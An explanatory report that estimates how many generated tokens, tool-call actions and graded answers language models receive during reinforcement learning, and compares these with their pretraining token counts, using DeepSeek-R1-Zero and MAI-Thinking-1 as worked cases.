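# How many actions and observations reinforcement learning gives language models, compared with pretraining tokens

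## What is being counted, and what is it compared with?

A language model is a program that continues text. Its developers first train it to predict trillions of word-pieces from web pages, books and code, mostly written by people for other people. Sceptics object that a model trained this way only observes text and never acts. Its training text contains many statements that aspirin relieves headaches and that a missing bracket breaks a program, but the model has never given anyone an aspirin or deleted a bracket. Sceptics argue that it therefore lacks the experience from which people and animals learn cause and effect.

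Others reply that the description is out of date. Many developers now follow pretraining with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks itself. When this training is *agentic*, the attempts include running commands on a computer and reading the results. *VerlTool* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues, 2025), which presents a software framework for such training, likens models without tools to a "brain in a vat" and proposes training with tools as the remedy. The sceptics answer that this new experience is tiny compared with the pretraining text. That may well be true, but it is a claim about a ratio, and people who argue about it often count quite different things in both the numerator and the denominator.

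### The stages of training

A *token* is the unit of text that a model reads and writes, such as a short word, a fragment of a longer one, or a punctuation mark. *Pretraining* is the long first stage of training. At each position in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. A pretraining token here means one token of existing text that the model is trained to predict, counted each time it is used in training.

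*Mid-training* is a shorter stage with the same objective as pretraining and more carefully selected data. One reason for it is to train the model on longer stretches of text. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, 2026) gives 4,000 to 8,000 tokens as the usual stretch in pretraining, far too short for a whole software repository or a long working session. The team's own mid-training at NVIDIA uses stretches of 256,000 tokens. Developers then usually add supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce worked examples of the behaviour they want. The fuller version of that step in Singhal and colleagues' work took 100 billion tokens. Supervised fine-tuning still involves predicting text that already exists, so it belongs with pretraining in this comparison, although the totals below leave it out.

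In *reinforcement learning* nobody supplies the text. The model receives a task and writes an attempt, and a grader turns the attempt into a number, the *reward*. In the simplest rule that Jiang and colleagues give, the reward is 1 if the answer matches a reference answer and −1 otherwise. One complete attempt, with everything the model wrote and everything it received, is a *rollout*. A reward means little alone, so developers sample several rollouts of the same task (their number is the *group size*) and compare them. The team behind *GLM-5* (2026), a model from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, used groups of 32 in its reasoning training and scored each rollout by

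advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

Suppose 8 of the 32 attempts succeed, with reward 1 for success and 0 for failure. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each success gets +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. The update then makes the tokens of the successful attempts more probable and the tokens of the failed attempts less probable.

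None of this requires any contact with a computer system. A model can only emit text, and for the text to do anything a surrounding program has to recognise part of it as a command. In Jiang and colleagues' framework the model's segment ends with an agreed marker, for instance the closing tag of a block of Python code. The program cuts out the code, executes it and appends the output to the session, and the model continues from there. The command is a *tool call*, and what comes back is an *observation*. Jiang and colleagues write the whole rollout as a sequence

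a₀, o₀, a₁, o₁, …, aₙ₋₁, oₙ₋₁, aₙ

in which each *a* is a segment the model wrote and each *o* a reply from a tool. There are *n* replies and *n* + 1 segments, because nothing answers the last one except the grader.

### Watching and intervening

Observing a variable means recording whatever value it takes, while intervening means setting the value yourself and seeing what follows. The two can lead to very different conclusions. Suppose a company runs 100 new servers, which answer a request in 1 second, and 100 old ones, which take 3 seconds. Caching doesn't affect either time, but engineers have switched it on for 90 of the new servers and 10 of the old. In the logs, servers with caching average 1.2 seconds and those without it average 2.8, so someone who only reads the logs may conclude that caching more than halves the wait. An engineer who switches caching on or off on a single server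 and times it will find no change.

Statisticians who follow Judea Pearl write the first quantity as P(time | caching on) and the second as P(time | do(caching on)), where "do" marks a value set from outside. A million more log entries would only make the misleading averages of 1.2 and 2.8 more precise. The logs can still give the right answer if they also record each machine's age. Learning from logs therefore depends on whether the right variables were recorded, while an experimenter who switches caching on and off doesn't need that record. This is why the sceptics give so much weight to the kind of experience a model has had, whatever the amount.

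For most purposes, the sensible unit to count is the executed command, and the tokens that spell it out are secondary. A token counts as an intervention here only insofar as something outside the model responds to it, although every sampled token is an intervention in the trivial sense that later text depends on it. When the model writes out its reasoning, only the model itself responds. If it writes that a test fails because a list is empty, the following tokens come from whatever its weights already encode about tests and lists, and no outside reply corrects the statement if it is false. When a computer executes a command, the reply comes from an interpreter and a file system, whose behaviour does not depend on what the model predicted.

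A final answer scored by a grader is hard to classify. The grader is outside the model, but it typically returns a single number after the attempt has ended, when the model can no longer try anything else in response. One could defend calling this a minimal intervention, but it seems better to count *graded answers* separately, so that anyone who disagrees can add them back in.

### One rollout, counted

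The following example rollout uses made-up round numbers. The model receives a 200-token description of its task, which is to fix a function that computes the average of a list and sometimes crashes.

The model writes 150 tokens of reasoning and then a 15-token command that runs the project's tests. The environment returns 400 tokens of output, ending in a division-by-zero error. The model writes 90 more tokens of reasoning and a 60-token command that rewrites the function so that an empty list no longer causes the crash, and the environment confirms the edit in 25 tokens. The model then writes another 30 tokens of reasoning and a 15-token command that reruns the tests, which print 175 tokens and show no failures. The model ends with a 40-token summary. The grader runs hidden tests on the repaired files only after that, and assigns a reward of 1.

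| Step | Reasoning tokens | Action tokens | Observation tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the tests | 150 | 15 | 400 |
| Rewrite the function | 90 | 60 | 25 |
| Run the tests again | 30 | 15 | 175 |
| Total | 270 | 90 | 600 |

The rollout therefore contains three *actions*, made up of 90 *action tokens*, and 600 *observation tokens*. The model wrote 400 *generated tokens*: 270 for reasoning, 90 for the actions and 40 for the closing summary. There is one graded answer.

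The definition of "action token" can change these figures a lot. Jiang and colleagues use the term for everything in the segments *a*, including reasoning, so by their count this rollout has 400 action tokens, not the 90 in the table. Their definition suits their purpose, since reinforcement learning adjusts both the model's reasoning and its commands, but it doesn't suit a question about intervention, because it would count every sentence of reasoning as an experiment.

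Each observation counts once, however often the model re-reads it. This matters because the model's earlier context remains available at every later step, and some systems report all of it as input each time. In the example, the input is 200 tokens at the first step, then 765, then 940, and 1,160 before the closing summary. The sum is 3,065, about five times the 600 tokens that the environment returned. If the model runs a command again and gets the same text back, the second copy also counts, because the environment responded twice.

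A command that ends in an error message still counts as an action, and often an informative one. Text that resembles a command is not an action unless the surrounding program recognises and executes it. Both counts exclude the task description, because the model neither generates it nor observes it in the sense used here.

Generated tokens and observation tokens can each be expressed as a percentage of pretraining tokens, but actions cannot, because pretraining text is not measured in actions. The number of actions therefore has to be reported as a count, and its size is easier to judge against the number of tasks or of distinct things tried.

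### How much reading there is

Developers of open models commonly publish their pretraining token counts. DeepSeek-V3 was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to DeepSeek-AI's technical report of December 2024. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives 32 trillion for the smaller of its two successors, Flash, and 33 trillion for the larger, Pro. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a corpus of 25 trillion tokens. MAI-Base-1, the base model for Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1*, was trained on 30 trillion tokens, followed by mid-training phases of 3.4 trillion and 150 billion. GLM-5 was trained on 27 trillion, followed by mid-training steps of 1 trillion, 500 billion and 50 billion. The abstract of *Kimi K3* (2026) gives the model's size, 2.8 trillion parameters, but no token total. Its predecessor was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, according to the Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025).

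| Model | Tokens before reinforcement learning | One per cent of that |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.8 trillion | 148 billion |
| Kimi K2 | 15.5 trillion | 155 billion |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 25 trillion | 250 billion |
| GLM-5 | 27 trillion + 1.55 trillion mid-training | about 286 billion |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 33 trillion | 330 billion |
| MAI-Base-1 | 30 trillion + 3.55 trillion mid-training | about 336 billion |

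The largest pretraining total is 2.3 times the smallest. The same amount of reinforcement learning would therefore be less than half as large relative to MAI-Base-1's pretraining as to DeepSeek-V3's. For a fair ratio, both numbers should come from the same model wherever its developer has published them.

Even then, the amount of text in a token varies somewhat. Each developer chooses a tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, and a tokenizer that cuts text into longer pieces produces fewer tokens from the same text. The tokenizer in *Motif 3* (2026), for example, can merge several words into one token, and the model's 12.5 trillion tokens correspond to more than 15 trillion under any of the other tokenizers in the paper's comparison. An error of about 20 per cent is tolerable here, but a difference such as that between 14.8 and 15.5 trillion is too small to mean much.

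Tokens also differ in how much arithmetic they require. In the sparse designs now common among large models, each token passes through only some of the weights, called the *active parameters*. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 49 billion active parameters out of 1.6 trillion, and Flash has 13 billion out of 284 billion. The arithmetic per token grows roughly with the number of active parameters, so Pro's pretraining took nearly four times as much arithmetic as Flash's (49 × 33 against 13 × 32) on a similar number of tokens. Some developers report reinforcement learning as a *compute share*, its compute divided by that of pretraining, which does not translate directly into a share of tokens.

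### Tokens seen and unique text

The totals in the table count a token each time a model trains on it. Some text is used several times, and much of the available text is never used. Microsoft AI published a breakdown of MAI-Base-1's 30 trillion pretraining tokens. The model trained on 16.4 trillion tokens of code, a little over two passes through 7.4 trillion unique tokens. It made more than five passes through about 0.3 trillion unique tokens of mathematics. But it used only 4.5 trillion of the 8.1 trillion unique tokens of general web text, and 0.5 trillion of another 8.1 trillion in the residual multilingual category.

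These figures imply that the run used at most 16.9 trillion distinct tokens, or 56% of the 30 trillion it processed. The repeated families (code, science and engineering, mathematics, books and journals) contain 7.4 + 2.2 + 0.3 + 0.6 = 10.5 trillion unique tokens. The developers sampled the other families (PDFs, web text, other languages) less than once on average, so their distinct tokens cannot exceed the 1.4 + 4.5 + 0.5 = 6.4 trillion used in training. Mid-training drew on the same corpus and added no new source.

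This report uses pretraining tokens seen as the denominator, which measures how much of the training consisted of prediction. Unique text is arguably a better measure of how much of the world the model has read about, and using it would make MAI-Base-1's reinforcement learning look about 1.8 times larger relative to pretraining. But the reinforcement learning count would then have to exclude repetition too, since reinforcement learning also returns to the same tasks many times.

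### How passive the reading is

The sceptical argument usually treats everything in the denominator as passive text, which is close to right for pretraining in the narrow sense. Singhal and colleagues state that pretraining corpora usually contain almost no agent interactions, and they name NVIDIA's own corpus as an example. But although the model learns passively from this text, the text is full of other people's interventions. GLM-5's mid-training data, for example, includes about 160 billion unique tokens built from some 10 million pairs of a problem report and the code change that goes with it. Such records often lack the computer's output. Singhal and colleagues noticed this gap in their own data and added raw system logs and the output of automated builds, around 6 billion tokens of a 500-billion-token run.

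Recorded agent sessions go a step further, since they contain both the command and the reply. Several developers now put them into the prediction stage:

- *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) lists tool-use trajectories within its pretraining data of about 8.2 trillion tokens.
- DeepSeek-V4's developers added agentic data in mid-training, and GLM-5's gave synthetic agent trajectories more weight in the later steps of theirs.
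- *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) describes two phases of mid-training, the first with reasoning traces in the mix and the second with tool-use sessions. Even its pretraining was not plain prediction of text, because the smaller model learned from the probabilities that a larger one, Muse Spark, had assigned to possible next tokens.
- *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) includes a mid-training step on agentic software engineering for the Super model.

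Most of these descriptions give no amounts, but Singhal and colleagues report theirs in detail. Their recorded sessions contain 39.4 billion unique tokens in more than a million trajectories, with about 30 million tool calls, or roughly one call per 1,300 tokens. Training passed over this material 1.28 times, for a total of 50.3 billion tokens, or 10% of the mid-training run. That would be 0.2% of a pretraining corpus of 25 trillion tokens. The model learned to predict fewer tokens than this, because the developers exclude tool output from the training objective. In *TrajLong* (2026), another mid-training experiment, similar exclusions left only 22.5% of the tokens in recorded coding sessions, and 9.8% in recorded search sessions, as prediction targets.

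Those 30 million calls belong in the denominator, with the pretraining tokens. A computer did execute the commands, but another model chose them, usually an earlier or larger one, and the model in training reads the results like any other text. Such data can still be worth a lot. Singhal and colleagues gave a small Nemotron model (30 billion parameters, 3 billion active) 100 billion tokens of mid-training, once with the recorded sessions and once without, followed by the same supervised fine-tuning each time. On SWE-bench Verified, a test built from real software faults, the model solved 59.7% of the tasks without mid-training, 60.5% with mid-training but no recorded sessions, and 63.5% with the sessions included. The sessions made up about a tenth of the data but accounted for most of the gain. The experiment covered only one model of modest size, and results were noisier on a second test,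 of work in a command-line terminal. The comparison also doesn't show how much of the gain came from learning about causes and how much from learning the format and habits of agent work.

Synthetic text, which a language model wrote, complicates the denominator in a different way. NVIDIA released synthetic pretraining data on topics such as algorithms, formal logic and economics alongside Nemotron 3 Super. DeepSeek-V4's developers filtered automatically generated and templated pages out of their web data because they were concerned that training on such material degrades models. GLM-5's developers tried to keep synthetic text out of the mathematics and science part of pretraining, but added synthetic agent sessions in mid-training. All of these corpora only partly fit the sceptic's picture of a model reading what people wrote, though none of the three reports gives an overall share of model-written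 text.

Microsoft AI was the strictest about excluding text written by language models. It added no such text to the pretraining data, tried to detect and remove it from the web pages it collected, and drew the mid-training data from the same corpus. Some model-written pages will have slipped through, since the web text runs to September 2025. But Microsoft AI gave the model no reasoning traces to imitate before reinforcement learning began, so MAI-Base-1 comes closest to the clean comparison assumed in the dispute, between the model's own attempts and other people's writing.

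## How many tokens do models write during reinforcement learning?

Developers who publish an exact pretraining total often leave readers to work out how much the model wrote afterwards. The calculation takes three numbers:

generated tokens = training steps × rollouts per step × mean length of a rollout

A *training step* is one update of the model's weights. The number of rollouts per step is the number of tasks in the batch multiplied by the group size. The mean length is the average number of tokens the model writes per rollout across all of training. Suppose a small run takes 1,000 steps, each with 64 tasks and 8 rollouts per task, and the rollouts average 3,000 tokens. The model then writes 1,000 × 64 × 8 × 3,000 tokens, or about 1.5 billion.

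The mean rollout length is the number most likely to be missing. Developers choose the batch and group sizes in advance, so any list of settings includes them, usually with a limit on rollout length. The mean length depends on how rollouts change during training, and a paper may show it only as a curve or leave it out. Using the final length or the limit instead can greatly overestimate the total. If the rollouts in the example grew steadily from 1,000 tokens to 5,000, using the final length would give 2.6 billion tokens, two-thirds more than the actual total. Using a limit of 32,768 would give 16.8 billion, about 11 times the actual total.

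For agentic training, the mean length must also exclude observation tokens.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The best-documented early case is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained from the base version of DeepSeek-V3 by reinforcement learning, with no supervised fine-tuning. For each problem in mathematics, programming, science or logic, the model wrote out its reasoning and then an answer. A program compared the answer with a reference or, for programming problems, ran the code on test cases. The model had no tools, so each rollout contained one graded answer and no actions.

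Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the version of the work that appeared in *Nature*, give the first two factors. Training ran for 10,400 steps, and each step used 32 questions with 16 rollouts per question, or 512 rollouts:

10,400 × 512 = 5,324,800 rollouts.

The model wrote 8,192 rollouts at a time, and DeepSeek split them at random into 16 batches of 512 and updated the weights once on each. Guo and colleagues define a training step as a single update, which gives a total of 5.3 million rollouts. If a step meant the whole cycle of writing and updating, the total would be 85 million.

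At 32 questions per step, the run drew 332,800 questions. Guo and colleagues equate the run with 1.6 passes over the data, which implies a set of about 208,000 questions, but the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* lists only about 80,000 reasoning questions. Perhaps R1-Zero trained on a larger set than the supplement lists. If it instead made 1.6 passes over 80,000 questions, it wrote only about 2 million rollouts, and every total below would be about 60% smaller. The step count and batch size seem the safer basis for the totals because they are explicit and agree with each other.

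For the mean length, an assumption of 5,000 to 10,000 tokens gives

5,324,800 × 5,000 = 26.6 billion tokens

5,324,800 × 10,000 = 53.2 billion tokens

or 0.2 to 0.4% of the 14.8 trillion tokens on which DeepSeek pretrained the base model.

Two pieces of evidence support this range. *What went into training DeepSeek R1*, an analysis by the research organisation Epoch AI, estimated an average of about 4,000 tokens per rollout from the length curve in the original preprint, which covered roughly the first 8,000 steps. It put the length at the end of that curve near 8,000 tokens. At step 8,200, DeepSeek raised the limit from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and the rollouts became substantially longer. If the mean was 4,000 up to that step, the model had written 16.8 billion tokens. If the remaining 2,200 steps averaged 10,000 tokens per rollout, they added 11.3 billion, and the mean for the whole run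 was about 5,300. For that mean to reach 10,000, the last 2,200 steps would have had to average about 32,000 tokens, half the new limit. The lower half of the range therefore looks more likely.

The fine-tuning examples that DeepSeek later collected for a related model, DeepSeek-R1, provide the other evidence. The supplement gives average lengths of 6,094 tokens for mathematics, 7,436 for code, 4,929 for science and 2,739 for logic. The average across all these examples is about 6,470 tokens. If R1-Zero's rollouts were that long, it would have written 34 billion tokens in total, or 0.23% of the number in pretraining. These lengths are only a rough guide to R1-Zero's own rollouts, because a different model wrote most of the reasoning examples and DeepSeek kept only those that were correct and readable.

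An upper limit needs no assumption about the mean at all. If every rollout had run to the length limit, the model would have written

8,200 × 512 × 32,768 + 2,200 × 512 × 65,536 = 211 billion tokens,

or 1.4% of pretraining. So on the published settings, R1-Zero cannot have written as much as one-seventieth of what its base model had read, and it probably wrote between a five-hundredth and a three-hundredth.

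### What happens when a factor is missing

Epoch AI also estimated the total for this run, and got a very different answer. It worked from the first version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the preprint that preceded the *Nature* article, which stated neither the number of questions per step nor the group size. Epoch AI borrowed both from earlier work by DeepSeek, 1,024 questions and groups of 64, and calculated

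8,000 × 1,024 × 64 × 4,000 = 2.1 trillion tokens.

That would be 14% of pretraining, 40 to 80 times the estimate above. The revised preprint supplies the missing settings, which explain the difference. Epoch AI assumed that the model wrote 65,536 rollouts at a time, but it wrote 8,192. Epoch AI also assumed one update per batch of writing, but DeepSeek made 16. Together these assumptions overstate the rollouts per step by a factor of 8 × 16 = 128. The longer run and the longer rollouts near its end offset part of the error.

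Epoch AI had named these two settings as its biggest source of uncertainty, although its example of a possible error was an overestimate by a factor of 2. The figures it borrowed were reasonable guesses, since the same company had used them with the same algorithm. But anyone who estimates the output of an undocumented run from another developer's settings could easily be wrong by as much as Epoch AI was, in either direction. If such an estimate comes to "a few per cent of pretraining", the true value could be well under 0.1%.

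### From R1-Zero to DeepSeek-R1

The total is less certain for DeepSeek-R1, the model that most people used. DeepSeek went back to the base model instead of continuing to train R1-Zero. It fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand examples and ran reinforcement learning. It then did another round of fine-tuning, on about 800,000 examples, and a last stage of reinforcement learning.

The first of the two reinforcement learning stages again used 512 rollouts per step with a limit of 32,768 tokens, but Guo and colleagues don't report the number of steps. Assuming the same mean of 5,000 to 10,000 tokens per rollout, every 1,000 steps would have produced 2.6 to 5.1 billion tokens. The last stage took 1,700 steps and kept most of the earlier settings. If it also kept the batch size, it produced 870,400 rollouts and about 4 to 9 billion tokens.

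If the first stage was as long as R1-Zero's run, DeepSeek-R1 wrote 31 to 62 billion tokens in reinforcement learning, again 0.2 to 0.4% of pretraining. Adding R1-Zero's output would double that to between 0.4 and 0.8%. But R1-Zero's 5.3 million rollouts probably shouldn't count as DeepSeek-R1's experience, because they changed the weights of a different copy of the model. R1-Zero did supply reasoning for the few thousand starting examples, but human annotators and DeepSeek-V3 rewrote it before R1 trained on it.

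### MAI-Thinking-1

Microsoft AI worked on a much larger scale. It did three reinforcement learning runs, which it calls *climbs*, each starting from the mid-trained base model. One produced a specialist in science, mathematics and competitive programming, another in agentic coding and tool use, and the third in helpfulness and safety. It then merged the specialists by fine-tuning a single model on their rollouts, and finished with a lighter climb.

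Microsoft AI gives a batch size of 7,040 "after packing", and a cap of 12,000 on the number of separate sequences. *Packing* means placing several short rollouts end to end in one row of fixed length, so that the hardware doesn't process empty space. A batch therefore has 7,040 rows, which together hold at most 12,000 rollouts. That is 23 times as many rollouts as in one of R1-Zero's batches. With the usual group size of 128, a full batch would cover about 94 tasks.

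The limit on length rose in stages, from about 8,000 tokens (8k) through 16k, 32k and 64k to 128k, or 131,072. If the rows in the last stage were that long and completely full, each step would use

7,040 × 131,072 = 923 million tokens,

or 0.92 trillion per 1,000 steps. That is 2.8% of the 33.55 trillion tokens of pretraining and mid-training.

The rows were probably nowhere near full. Since a batch holds at most 12,000 rollouts, filling it would require an average of about 77,000 tokens per rollout. Microsoft AI mentions in passing that raising the limit did not slow its training steps in proportion, because many rollouts were short. That is hard to reconcile with an average of 77,000. A more useful calculation starts from the cap on rollouts and varies the mean length:

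| Mean length of a rollout | Tokens per 1,000 steps, at 12,000 rollouts per step | Steps needed for 1 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 60 billion | 16,700 |
| 10,000 | 120 billion | 8,300 |
| 20,000 | 240 billion | 4,200 |
| 40,000 | 480 billion | 2,100 |
| 76,900 (every row full) | 923 billion | 1,100 |

Microsoft AI reports "many thousands of steps". Its list of settings gives the five length limits but not the number of steps at each. The token total depends heavily on these numbers, because a step at the 8k limit uses at most 98 million tokens (12,000 × 8,192), about a ninth of the maximum at 128k.

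The reward also held the lengths down for most of the run. Up to the 64k stage, Microsoft AI subtracted a penalty from each rollout's reward:

penalty = 0.25 × pass rate of the task × length of the rollout / length limit.

On a task that the model solves 80% of the time, a rollout half as long as the limit loses 0.25 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.1. On a task that it solves 10% of the time, the same rollout loses about 0.01. The penalty therefore discourages long reasoning on easy tasks and has little effect on hard ones. Microsoft AI removed the penalty at the 128k stage, so the model could write longer rollouts there both because the limit was higher and because length was no longer penalized.

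R1-Zero wrote an estimated 27 to 53 billion tokens, 13 to 25% of the 211 billion it could have written, which gives a rough idea of how much of a limit a model uses. If a Microsoft climb used the same fraction, filled its quota of 12,000 rollouts at every step, and spent 1,000 steps at each of the five limits, it would have trained on 0.4 to 0.8 trillion tokens, or about 1 to 2% of what the base model had read. Any of these assumptions could be wrong. More time at 128k would raise the total quickly, since each further 1,000 steps there would add 0.2 to 0.4 trillion tokens under the same assumptions.

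So the total could reach the trillions, particularly when the climbs are added together. One trillion tokens would be 3% of pretraining and mid-training, and a single climb could reach that in about 4,200 steps with an average length of 20,000 tokens. To match all 33.55 trillion tokens of pretraining and mid-training, the model would need about 36,000 steps, even with every row full at the longest limit.

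Even the trillion is probably too high, for two reasons. First, the rows in the agentic climb contain tool output as well as the model's own writing, and Microsoft AI notes that the model often writes little at each turn of a long session. Second, as with DeepSeek-R1, most of the rollouts trained models other than the one released. MAI-Thinking-1 learned from a selection of the specialists' successful rollouts and from its own final climb, which Microsoft AI calls lightweight. Microsoft AI also restarted some climbs, either after a crash or to move to a newer base model, by fine-tuning a mid-trained model on rollouts from the earlier run and continuing from there. About a million rollouts were enough to recover the earlier performance, a small part of what such a run produces, since 1,000 full batches contain 12 million.

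### The runs side by side

In the following table, P marks a published figure and I an inferred one.

| Run | Steps | Rollouts per step | Length in tokens | Total tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 10,400 (P) | 512 (P) | limit 32,768, later 65,536 (P); mean 5,000–10,000 (I) | 27–53 billion (I) |
| The same run, as first estimated by Epoch AI | 8,000 (I) | 65,536 (I) | mean 4,000 (I) | 2.1 trillion (I) |
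| DeepSeek-R1, first stage | not stated | 512 (P) | limit 32,768 (P); mean 5,000–10,000 (I) | 2.6–5.1 billion per 1,000 steps (I) |
| DeepSeek-R1, second stage | 1,700 (P) | 512 (I) | limit 32,768 (I); mean 5,000–10,000 (I) | 4–9 billion (I) |
| MAI-Thinking-1 specialist, 8k limit | not stated | at most 12,000 (P) | limit 8,192 (P) | at most 98 billion per 1,000 steps (I) |
| MAI-Thinking-1 specialist, 128k limit | not stated | at most 12,000 (P) | limit 131,072 (P) | at most 0.92 trillion per 1,000 steps (I) |

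None of the totals in the last column are published figures. The number of steps and the batch sizes are mostly known, and nearly all of the remaining uncertainty about DeepSeek's runs comes from the mean length. For Microsoft's, it comes from the mean length and the number of steps at each limit, which are multiplied together. A developer could remove the uncertainty by publishing the total number of tokens sampled during the run.

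The growth from R1-Zero to Microsoft's model is nevertheless clear. At the means assumed above, 1,000 steps of R1-Zero's training produced 2.6 to 5.1 billion tokens. If the model uses the same share of its limit, 1,000 steps of a Microsoft climb at the 128k limit would use 200 to 400 billion, about 80 times as many. The pretraining total only about doubled, from 14.8 to 33.55 trillion. An argument based on R1-Zero's fraction of a per cent is therefore out of date for more recent models, even if the share is still small.

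### Rollouts that never reach training

The Microsoft figures above cover only the rollouts that entered a training batch. The model wrote more, but Microsoft AI discards many rollouts before any update. Comparing a group of attempts at the same task provides little training signal when nearly all of them succeed or nearly all fail. To avoid writing 128 long rollouts for such a task, the system first writes 16 and checks the results.

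It drops the task unless the pass rate of these first rollouts lies between 0.05 and 0.8, which means that between 1 and 12 of the 16 must succeed. If the task survives, the model writes the rest of the group. The system then applies a stricter test to the whole group, with a range of 0.1 to 0.8, or 13 to 102 successes out of 128. (In one place Microsoft AI gives 128 as the total number of rollouts, and in another as the number added to the first 16. The calculations here use 128 as the total.)

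The number of rollouts the model writes for a task, and the share it trains on, depend on how hard the task is for the model at that moment. A task with a true success rate of 50% passes the early test about 99 times in 100, and nearly all of its rollouts go into training. If the success rate is 2%, the model has a 28% chance of succeeding at least once in its first 16 attempts. When it does, it writes another 112 rollouts, which will almost certainly contain too few successes to pass the second test. On average, the model writes 47 rollouts for such a task and trains on none of them.

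Suppose that, of 100 tasks, 50 fail the early test, another 10 fail the later one and 40 survive. The model writes

50 × 16 + 50 × 128 = 7,200 rollouts

and trains on 40 × 128 = 5,120 of them, so it has written 1.4 times as much as it learns from. Without the early test it would have written 12,800 rollouts for the same 5,120. If 90 of the 100 tasks failed the early test and the other 10 survived, the ratio would be 2.1. These proportions are invented, but they suggest that the filter could plausibly add half again to the number of generated tokens, or double it. It is unlikely to multiply the number by ten unless the tasks are very badly matched to the model.

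Microsoft AI also discards rollouts that are too old. Its system generates rollouts while training continues, and the copy of the model that generates them receives new weights after every five updates. The system excludes a rollout from training if the weights that produced it are more than eight transfers, or 40 updates, behind. This rule probably affects long rollouts most, which take the most time to finish and tend to come from the hardest problems. If so, the discarded share of tokens is larger than the discarded share of rollouts.

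DeepSeek describes no such filter for R1-Zero. The 8,192 rollouts in each cycle were divided among 16 updates, and each rollout was used once, so the number of tokens generated in that run equals the number used in training.

The smaller number seems fairer to compare with pretraining totals, which also leave out web pages that the developer collected and then discarded. A discarded rollout has some influence on training, because its result helps decide whether the task stays in the batch, but its text never changes the weights. The larger number is the better measure of how much a model has done, regardless of what it learned from it.

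### What the tokens are spent on

Most of this writing probably comes from tasks in which nothing outside the model responds until the end. Microsoft AI gives a breakdown of the rollouts with which it merged its three specialists:

| Kind of task | Share of rollouts | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Science, mathematics and competitive programming | 56% | 89% |
| Agentic tasks | 11% | 9% |
| Helpfulness and safety | 33% | 2% |

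The developers chose this mixture, so it shows the relative lengths of rollouts but not how much each climb produced. Dividing the token shares by the rollout shares shows that an average rollout in science, mathematics or programming is about twice as long as an agentic one and 26 times as long as one on helpfulness or safety. Microsoft AI also describes the science and programming climb as the longest of the three. It mixed tasks of the same kind into the agentic climb because they made that climb more stable. In these tasks the model writes its reasoning and an answer in one pass, as R1-Zero did.

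## How many actions are sent to an environment?

A token total doesn't reveal how often a model acted. A rollout of 10,000 tokens may contain ten commands or none. Actions need their own formula:

actions = agentic rollouts × mean tool calls per rollout

DeepSeek-R1-Zero had no tools, so none of its 5.3 million rollouts was agentic. Its training comes to 5.3 million graded answers and no actions.

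The grader did execute the programs that R1-Zero wrote, but only after each attempt had ended, so these executions don't count as actions. The distinction can change the count a great deal. Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Rufus-Air*, describe how Amazon trained an open base model of 106 billion parameters in eight successive stages. In the stage for competitive programming, the model wrote 8,192 attempts per round for 23 rounds and 4,096 per round for another 10:

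23 × 8,192 + 10 × 4,096 = 229,376 graded answers.

The grader ran each program on up to 50 tests, or as many as 11.5 million tests in total, but the model still sent no actions to an environment in this stage.

### The agentic training loop

Microsoft AI's agentic climb for MAI-Thinking-1 is a good example of what agentic training adds. Each software task comes as a container image, a packaged copy of a small Linux system. It holds a code repository as it stood before some real repair, along with everything needed to run the code. Each rollout gets a fresh container, and the system destroys it afterwards, so nothing carries over from one attempt to the next. The loop then runs as follows:

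1. The model reads the description of the problem, writes some reasoning and emits a tool call. It has two tools in these tasks. One runs a shell command, and the other displays files and edits them by replacing an exact piece of text.
2. The surrounding program recognises the call and passes it to the container, which by default has no network access.
3. The container executes the call. The program appends the output, including any error messages, to the session and leaves everything earlier in place.
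4. The model reads the longer session and decides what to do next.
5. The loop ends when the model replies without a tool call, or when the rollout exceeds its budget of steps, context length or time.

The grader runs its tests only after this, in the same container. The model's version has to pass the tests that failed before the original human repair and passed after it, without breaking the tests that passed all along. The model doesn't see the hidden tests during the rollout, but it can run the tests already in the repository as often as its budget allows, and each run is an action.

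Reinforcement learning also includes general tool use, such as managing an inventory or booking travel. The model's calls read and change records in a simulated service, often with more than 50 tools available. The grader can check the final state of the database.

Microsoft AI's pipeline started with 102 million code changes on GitHub and produced 265,617 verified software problems from 94,044 repositories. It also generated more than 130,000 tool-use tasks in over 150 synthetic environments. The number of actions also depends on how many times the model attempts each task and how many calls it makes per attempt. For example, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) generated 20,000 tasks in eight domains in *LOGIGEN*. If a model made 16 attempts at each task and 10 calls per attempt (both hypothetical numbers), one pass through the tasks would produce 3.2 million actions.

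Zeng and colleagues also point out that many tool-use exercises never execute anything. For example, a model asked about the weather in New York has to write a call to a weather function with the right city, and a checker compares the text with the expected call. Training on such exercises would contribute no actions, however many calls the model wrote. Zeng and colleagues build the rules of a business into a database in their own environments. If the model attempts a payment that the rules forbid, the database rejects it and returns an error, but the attempt still counts as an action.

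### Limits and averages

The first factor in the formula is often easy to find. The second is harder, because a published number of calls may be a limit rather than an average. For example, Microsoft AI allowed up to 1,000 steps per task when it tested the finished model on software problems. The total context was 256,000 tokens, so a rollout that used all 1,000 steps would average at most 256 tokens per step for reasoning, command and output together. Most rollouts would run out of context long before that. The limit also applied to evaluation, so we can't use it to estimate the average in training.

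The best-documented average comes from mathematics. *AgentMath* (Luo, Feng et al., 2025) trained models to solve competition problems with a Python interpreter. The model writes code, a sandbox runs it and returns the result, and the model continues reasoning. The limit on interpreter calls per rollout rose from 48 to 72 at training step 140 and to 96 at step 320, but the average rose only from 27 to 31 over the run.

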